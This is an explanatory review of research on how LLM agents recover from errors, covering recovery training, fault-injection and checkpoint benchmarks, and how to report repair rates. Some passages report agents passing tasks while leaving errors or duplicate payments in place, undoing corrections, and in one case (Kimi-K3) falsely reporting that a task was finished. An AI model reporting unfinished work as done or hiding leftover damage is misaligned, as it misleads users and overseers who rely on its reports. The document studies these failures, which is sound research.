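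The training also makes recovery easier than it is in practice, because the prompt states that the model's previous attempt failed and the model doesn't have to notice this itself. Even after training, the model recovered from at most 32% of errors in each category except tool use.

Results from agents that operate desktop programs are similar. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), adding recovery examples while keeping the total training data fixed raised success after an error from 12.1% to 22.1%, but raised success on ordinary OSWorld tasks only from 18.5% to 21.4%. Most of the gain in success after an error came from examples in which the agent finished the task within five steps of the error.

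In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 8,577 recoveries and tested it on tasks from a clean start. The share of tasks it passed at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows produced much smaller gains, so extra practice on familiar tasks is unlikely to explain the improvement.

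Reinforcement learning can improve recovery too. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 191 partial runs, each containing a failed tool call. The version trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. Both versions faced the same errors, so the difference can't come from one making easier mistakes. But the test covers only that next action.

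### Whether messier runs teach more

Successful runs with more mistakes aren't necessarily better for training. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt about 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained one set of models on its shortest successful runs and another on its longest. The longest runs averaged 3.8 steps with errors, compared with 2.7 for the shortest. Qwen3-32B passed 12.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on the longest runs and 13.9% after training on the shortest. The gap is only about one task, but it gives no sign that the extra mistakes and repairs helped.

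A second test supports the same conclusion. The model trained on DeepSeek's runs passed 19.1% when its training data was limited to 1,700 tasks on which no run contained an error message. It had passed 20.6% after training on 8,100 runs that included errors, so removing every visible error and almost four-fifths of the data lowered its pass rate by only 1.5 points.

These results are compatible with the gains from recovery training. In ReTerm, the model learned only from the recoveries, which a stronger model produced in response to real failures. Yang and colleagues apparently trained on whole runs, including the mistakes, many of which were probably small. Recovery seems worth teaching, but adding mistakes to the training data is a poor way to teach it.

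Yang and colleagues suggest that in good training runs, the agent looks before it acts and checks afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the four models they used as teachers, yet the models trained on its runs did worst. Opus 4.6 looked at the relevant file or folder before only 2.5% of its actions, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek. This fits the AgentLens data, in which Opus 4.6 produced nearly all of the passing runs that were very short and had no verification. An agent that already knows the answer can skip those checks and still pass, but a weaker model that copies it will skip them too.

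Whether a run passed turned out to be a poor guide to how useful it is for training. Qwen3-32B passed 16.1% of tasks after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs, and about 15.5% after training on 8,100 of Opus 4.6's successful ones. The smaller Qwen3-8B passed only 3.5% after training on the failed runs, compared with 5.6% after training on the successful ones, so learning from failures may require a more capable model. Sahoo and colleagues propose choosing training runs by quality score instead of by whether they passed, but haven't yet tested whether that produces better agents.

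## Testing whether an agent can recover

One repaired mistake is weak evidence that an agent can recover, because that ability depends on what the agent would do across a stated range of errors. In 2026, several research groups tested this directly by causing errors on purpose or by restarting agents just after a real one. They found much less recovery than studies of ordinary runs did. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) reports that the best of 12 models recovered completely without help in 16% of cases, whereas the agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired 52% of their errors. Much of the difference comes from which errors each group counted.

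### Recovery as an average over errors

Recovery ability can be written as an average:

$$R = \sum_e w_e \, p_e$$

Here $p_e$ is the chance that the agent repairs error $e$, given its tools, the feedback it gets and the steps it has left. The weight $w_e$ is that error's share of the range, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an agent that edits the wrong file repairs the edit 90% of the time if a test fails, and 20% of the time if no test covers the file. The same agent would repair 76% of these edits in projects where tests expose 80% of them, but only 34% in projects where tests expose 20%. A repair rate therefore means little without a description of the errors and the conditions.

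A single run shows one outcome for one error. Even a hundred repairs, if all of them followed a failed test, would be poor evidence that an agent can recover from silent errors.

### Other reasons a run survives an error

An agent can get past an error without being good at recovery. The table lists five ways this can happen and a test that would rule out each.

| Why the run survived | Test that rules it out |
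|---|---|
| A clear message told the agent what to do. | Give the agent the same error without the message. |
| The scaffold retried the action. | Log every request that reaches the tool, and separate the model's requests from automatic ones. |
| The task was forgiving. | Check whether the error is gone, as well as whether the task passed. |
| The agent guessed until something worked. | Limit the number of attempts, and count their side effects. |
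| The grader was lenient. | Inspect the full final state, and have people check a sample of the verdicts. |

An agent can appear skilled when it is only guessing. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right, an agent that makes five independent guesses succeeds 67% of the time. Guessing may be acceptable when each guess is a test run on a copy of the files, but not when each one sends a payment. Repeating the whole run helps expose lucky passes.

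The scaffold can hide an agent's ability to recover, as well as make an agent appear to have one. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, simulated memory faults by flipping two random bits in a model's weights before a run. In runs where this led to malformed tool calls, the agents still completed between 3.3% and 25.9% of tasks, depending on the model. When the fault made a model repeat one token endlessly, they completed none. But the benchmark's software treats such a reply as a lack of progress and ends the run. The 0% results from that rule, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done with another turn.

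### How the agent receives an error message

An agent can respond differently to the same error message depending on where the message appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* on 13 open-weight models, using three kinds of tool failure that each had a different correct response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, change the argument if it is wrong, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

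The scaffold normally puts the error message in the tool's result. With this arrangement, five of the first six models tested repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary faults, and one of the five never did. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and put the error in a note next to the user's request, those five models responded correctly almost every time.

The same arrangement could also do harm. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permission errors when the error message was in its usual place. It stopped after only 2% when the failed call was gone and a note about it followed the user's earlier request. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and an identically worded note came after it as a new message, the model stopped every time. The note's wording therefore can't explain the difference between the last two results.

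Woo and colleagues then built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Some of this gain may come from the note's advice on whether to retry, change the call or stop. The researchers found no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a set of longer tasks with both visible failures and silent data corruption.

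When a test gives the agent clear advice, the repair rate partly measures how well the agent follows instructions. The same model could also have different repair rates in two scaffolds just because they place the error message differently.

### Injected faults and the separation of competence from recovery

When an agent fails after an error, it may have been unable to do the task even without the error. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing every task in paired runs, one normal and one with an injected fault. The tasks use simulated business systems, such as payments, databases and customer records.

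The main fault these tests use is a lost confirmation, in which the server carries out a request but its reply never reaches the agent. If an agent renewing a subscription then sends the payment again, the customer pays twice. A run counts as recovered only if the agent finishes the task with no missing or duplicate effects.

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Among pairs where the normal run succeeded, the models recovered in 46.7% of the runs with a fault. Without that restriction, the figure would have been 39.0%, because it would have included tasks the models couldn't do anyway. For example, they failed one storage task every time, even without a fault, so their failures on it aren't evidence about recovery.

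But the 46.7% depends heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. In the simplest set-up, the scaffold resent a failed call up to three times. On five of the 12 tasks, the server could not recognise a repeated request, and this retry policy produced a duplicate every time. With the same policy, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in only 21% and 22% of runs, about half the rate of the small Llama models.

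Sah and colleagues then made every server recognise and ignore repeated requests. Gemini and GLM recovered in 97% of runs, up from 33% when only three of the 12 tasks had this protection. The models were unchanged, so the improvement came from the servers.

Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With simple retries, Gemini and GLM recovered in 78% of runs if the fault came before the server had changed anything, but in only 21% if it came after the change and before the confirmation. On four tasks, the fault could also stop a change halfway, and simple retries never recovered from that. Checking what had already happened before retrying raised recovery from these partial changes to 26%, but all of the successes came from one task. On the other three, the check missed the partial change or the agent had no suitable way to repair it.

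### Injected faults compared with checkpoint tests

A checkpoint test starts from an error that an agent made on its own. The software restores the conversation and the state of the system just after the error, and an agent continues from there. Because the saved state is the same each time, different agents can face the same mistake.

| | Injected faults | Checkpoint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | The experimenter | An agent's earlier run |
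| Typical sign of trouble | An error message or a missing reply | Often none, because the wrong action succeeded |
| Main strength | A matching run without the fault shows whether the agent could do the task. | The errors are ones that agents really make. |
| Main weakness | The faults may differ from agents' own mistakes. | The rule for choosing errors strongly affects the result. |

Agents' own mistakes seem to differ from those experimenters usually insert. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the original cause of 619 failed runs by desktop agents. Planning and perception errors, such as taking records from the wrong year, caused 57.3% of the failures, and execution errors, such as a wrong click, caused 19.1%. They estimate that execution errors make up 71.2% of the causes in GUI-Reflection, an earlier dataset with injected errors.

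Injected faults are better than checkpoints for testing how an agent handles an unreliable payment service, because the experimenter can control when the service fails. Checkpoints work better for testing whether an agent notices that it has changed the wrong customer's account.

### How SecondChance works

Dokme, Avsian and Heck published SecondChance in November 2026. Its errors come from 4,568 runs by ten open-weight models on three benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agents served telecom and banking customers. In BFCL, they used software tools to carry out a series of scripted requests. In AppWorld, they used simulated personal apps, such as payment apps.

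Software replayed these runs and flagged any change that departed from the reference solution. An AI scan then looked for flagged changes that might have been acceptable, and Dokme and colleagues reviewed the doubtful ones individually. This left 129 checkpoints where a wrong change was still in place and needed repair. They were chosen without regard to whether any agent later recovered. In one example, an agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system had reported success.

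Before testing any agent, they also checked whether each error could be fixed. For 57 checkpoints, they found a series of permitted actions that undid the error and ran those actions to confirm it. For 15, they proved from the benchmark's code that no available action could undo the error. For the other 57, it remained unknown whether the error could be undone.

An "impossible" error can sometimes be repaired in practice. In one BFCL run, the user asked the agent to add a stock to a watchlist, but the agent placed an order to buy it. The trading system can cancel an order but can't erase it, so the records could never match the reference again, though the user would probably have accepted a cancellation.

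Each model continued from each checkpoint under four conditions:

- With no help, it saw only the normal conversation.
- With a notice, it also read that an earlier action had been a mistake.
- With the location, it was told which action was wrong.
- With a repair plan, it also learned what the action had changed and how to undo it, if a way was known.

The ten open-weight models ran all 129 checkpoints. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol ran only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. This gave 5,760 continuations, one for each combination of model, checkpoint and condition.

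A recovery counted as complete only if the error was gone at the end, other protected data was intact, and the task passed its original test. In customer-service tasks, the agent also had to meet the customer's goal, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

### What SecondChance found

The percentages for all models cover the 1,437 usable combinations of model and checkpoint in each condition.

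| Help given | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model by a wide margin. On τ²-bench, the other 11 models corrected no errors until they had a plan.

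Telling most models that there was an error, or even which action was wrong, barely helped them. This suggests that, besides noticing the error, they had trouble working out what the action had changed and how to reverse it, which the plan explained. GPT-6.1-sol did benefit in τ²-bench from being told which action was wrong, correcting 14 of 38 errors instead of nine.

These rates are lower because they include errors with no known fix. GPT-6.1-sol ran 37 checkpoints with a known fix, and all its complete recoveries came from those. It recovered completely on 32% of them without help and 54% with a plan. But for 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, no model recovered in any condition.

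The choice of models and settings probably lowered the rates too. GPT-6.1-sol used low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini had reasoning switched off, and several of the open-weight models were small. The results don't show what the strongest models could do with more reasoning.

### Passing the task without fixing the error

Completing the task did not reliably show that the agent had repaired its mistake. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the task's test, but 40 of those left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment.

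The gap between passing the task and correcting the error was even larger for GPT-5.5, which Dokme and colleagues added in a smaller study. Each model had three attempts at each of 18 telecom errors with a known fix. Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the task in 36 of 54 attempts (67%) and corrected the error in none, while GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 (93%) and corrected the error in 27 (50%).

Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B with a plan corrected ten τ²-bench errors but completed no recoveries, because it didn't meet the customer's goal in any of the ten cases. Mentioning an error also didn't guarantee that the agent would fix it. On the telecom errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the mistake in 61% of its runs with a plan but corrected none of the errors.

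Some agents also undid their own corrections. Of the 168 continuations with a plan that corrected the error, 18 later reversed the correction. In a separate test on BFCL, the software made the correction for the agent, but the agent undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

The result also depends on whether an agent must consult the customer before fixing the error. The main scoring lets it fix the error first and explain afterwards, while a stricter rule requires it to explain the error and get the customer's consent first. In the smaller study, the stricter rule cut GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries from 32 to 2 when it knew only where the error was. When it had a plan, which told it to ask first, they fell only from 44 to 43. Most of the first drop therefore reflects a different view of good service rather than a weaker ability to find and fix errors.

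The labels have some weaknesses. For 102 of the 129 checkpoints, the judgement that an action was wrong rests on the software and the AI scan, without individual review. Two of the three authors checked the AI judge's 60 answers about recovery in ten conversations and agreed with all of them, but the sample is small.

### Desktop agents restarted from their own failures

CUA-Recovery tests agents on mistakes from their own earlier runs. Hu and colleagues had six agents carry out long desktop tasks and kept the runs that failed. They restarted each agent up to 25 steps after the original mistake, without warning it. People checked all 2,250 starting states in the test set.

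No agent recognised that something was wrong in more than 44.0% of cases, at any distance from the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that rate when it restarted five steps after the mistake, but it completed none of those tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest task completion rate, 25.5%, even though one success in three attempts was enough to count.

In one case, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became obvious only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

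Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs passed when the agent recognised the error, slightly more than the 12.2% that passed when it didn't. These pass rates must come from a different check than the 25.5%, because both of one agent's rates are above 30%, and its success rate in single attempts can't be higher than its chance of succeeding at least once in three.

Two features of the design make recovery especially hard. Hu and colleagues define the original mistake as the earliest one the agent didn't undo, which excludes every error the agent repaired by itself. They also restart the agent no later than the step where the error first becomes explicit, so the agent has to find the mistake before the system exposes it.

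Task difficulty could also explain some of the failures. All the states come from tasks that the agent had already failed, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often it would pass the same tasks from a clean start. They made these tasks by combining shorter ones. GPT-5.5 passed 85.0% of the shorter tasks, but the combined tasks are harder. Restarting each agent both just before and just after its mistake would show how much of the failure the mistake caused.

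Training improved error recognition far more than task completion. After a small Qwen model trained on recovery examples from the same project, it recognised 35.2% of its own earlier errors, up from 19.9%. It completed only 1.9% of tasks, up from 0.2%.

### Why natural repair rates are higher

The high and low rates are compatible because they cover different errors. In ordinary runs, many errors quickly become visible. For example, a click opens the wrong menu, and the next screenshot shows it. In ReInBench, the dataset behind the 52%, agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. SecondChance excludes failed tool calls because they don't change the system's state. Its errors are mainly actions that ran without failing but did the wrong thing.

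Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 60 visible and 40 silent. It repairs 80% of the visible ones and 10% of the silent ones.

| | Errors | Repaired | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Silent | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 48 |

The same agent has a repair rate of 52% in a count of natural repairs, but 10% in a test that uses only silent errors. A test like CUA-Recovery would start from errors the agent had left unrepaired, three-quarters of which are silent. If the agent were as likely to repair each type of error on a second attempt as on the first, it would repair about 28% of these unrepaired errors.

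Ordinary runs contain silent errors too, and these can be very damaging. Zhao and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place and saw no error message until step 23. Zhao and colleagues also had a separate model watch partial runs for signs of failure, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the agent's last chance to recover.

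Strict scoring accounts for only five percentage points of the gap. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of the SecondChance errors and met the extra requirements for complete recovery on 16%. Unfixable errors account for more of the gap. In the smaller study, the model had three attempts at each of the 37 errors with a known fix, and it corrected the error in 37% of attempts without help.

The natural rate also includes errors that went away without any sign that the agent had recognised them. Leaving those out lowers the repair rate from 52% to 39%. That is close to GPT-6.1-sol's 37%, but the models and tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

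In most SecondChance runs, agents also continue another model's work, which could make mistakes harder to find or easier to question. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates, since agents also did badly in CUA-Recovery, where they continued their own work. The choice of models matters more. The other 11 models in SecondChance almost never corrected an error without help, even when a fix was known.

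| Result | What it is good for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| ReInBench: agents repaired 52% of natural errors. | Estimating how often similar agents fix their errors on similar tasks | Whether an agent would find an error with no visible sign |
| SecondChance: the best model recovered completely in 16% of cases, or 27% with a plan. | Comparing agents on the same wrong changes | The share of all errors that agents repair in ordinary use |
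| CUA-Recovery: at most 25.5% of cases ended in success. | Estimating how often an agent could rescue a run that it had failed | How much of the failure comes from the mistake and how much from a hard task |
| UndoBench: agents recovered in 46.7% of runs after a lost confirmation. | Testing how a model and its scaffold cope with an unreliable service | Whether the model notices its own wrong decisions |

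### What a report on recovery should include

A short report can cover most of what these tests measure:

- **Repair rate by source of error.** Injected faults, the agent's own errors and errors inherited from another agent need separate rates. Each should come with the number of errors, the rule for choosing them and the share with a known fix.
- **Repair rate with and without feedback.** This should include at least one condition with no hint that anything is wrong.
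- **Durability.** This is the share of corrections still in place when the run ends.
- **Cost.** The number of model calls per complete recovery should include the calls spent on failed attempts.
- **Leftover damage.** This is the share of passing runs that leave the error, a duplicate or some other unwanted change behind.

The next table shows how the first four could look for three models on the 37 inherited errors with a known fix in τ²-bench and BFCL. The first column combines the three conditions without a plan, and the other columns cover runs with a plan.

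| Model | Corrected without a plan | Corrected with a plan | Complete recovery | Corrections that lasted | Calls per complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 43% | 81% | 54% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8% | 35% | 27% | 87% | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38% | 3% | 93% | 415 |

With a plan, Gemma and Llama corrected about the same share of errors. But Llama completed only one recovery in 37 runs, so it used about 15 times as many calls per recovery as Gemma.
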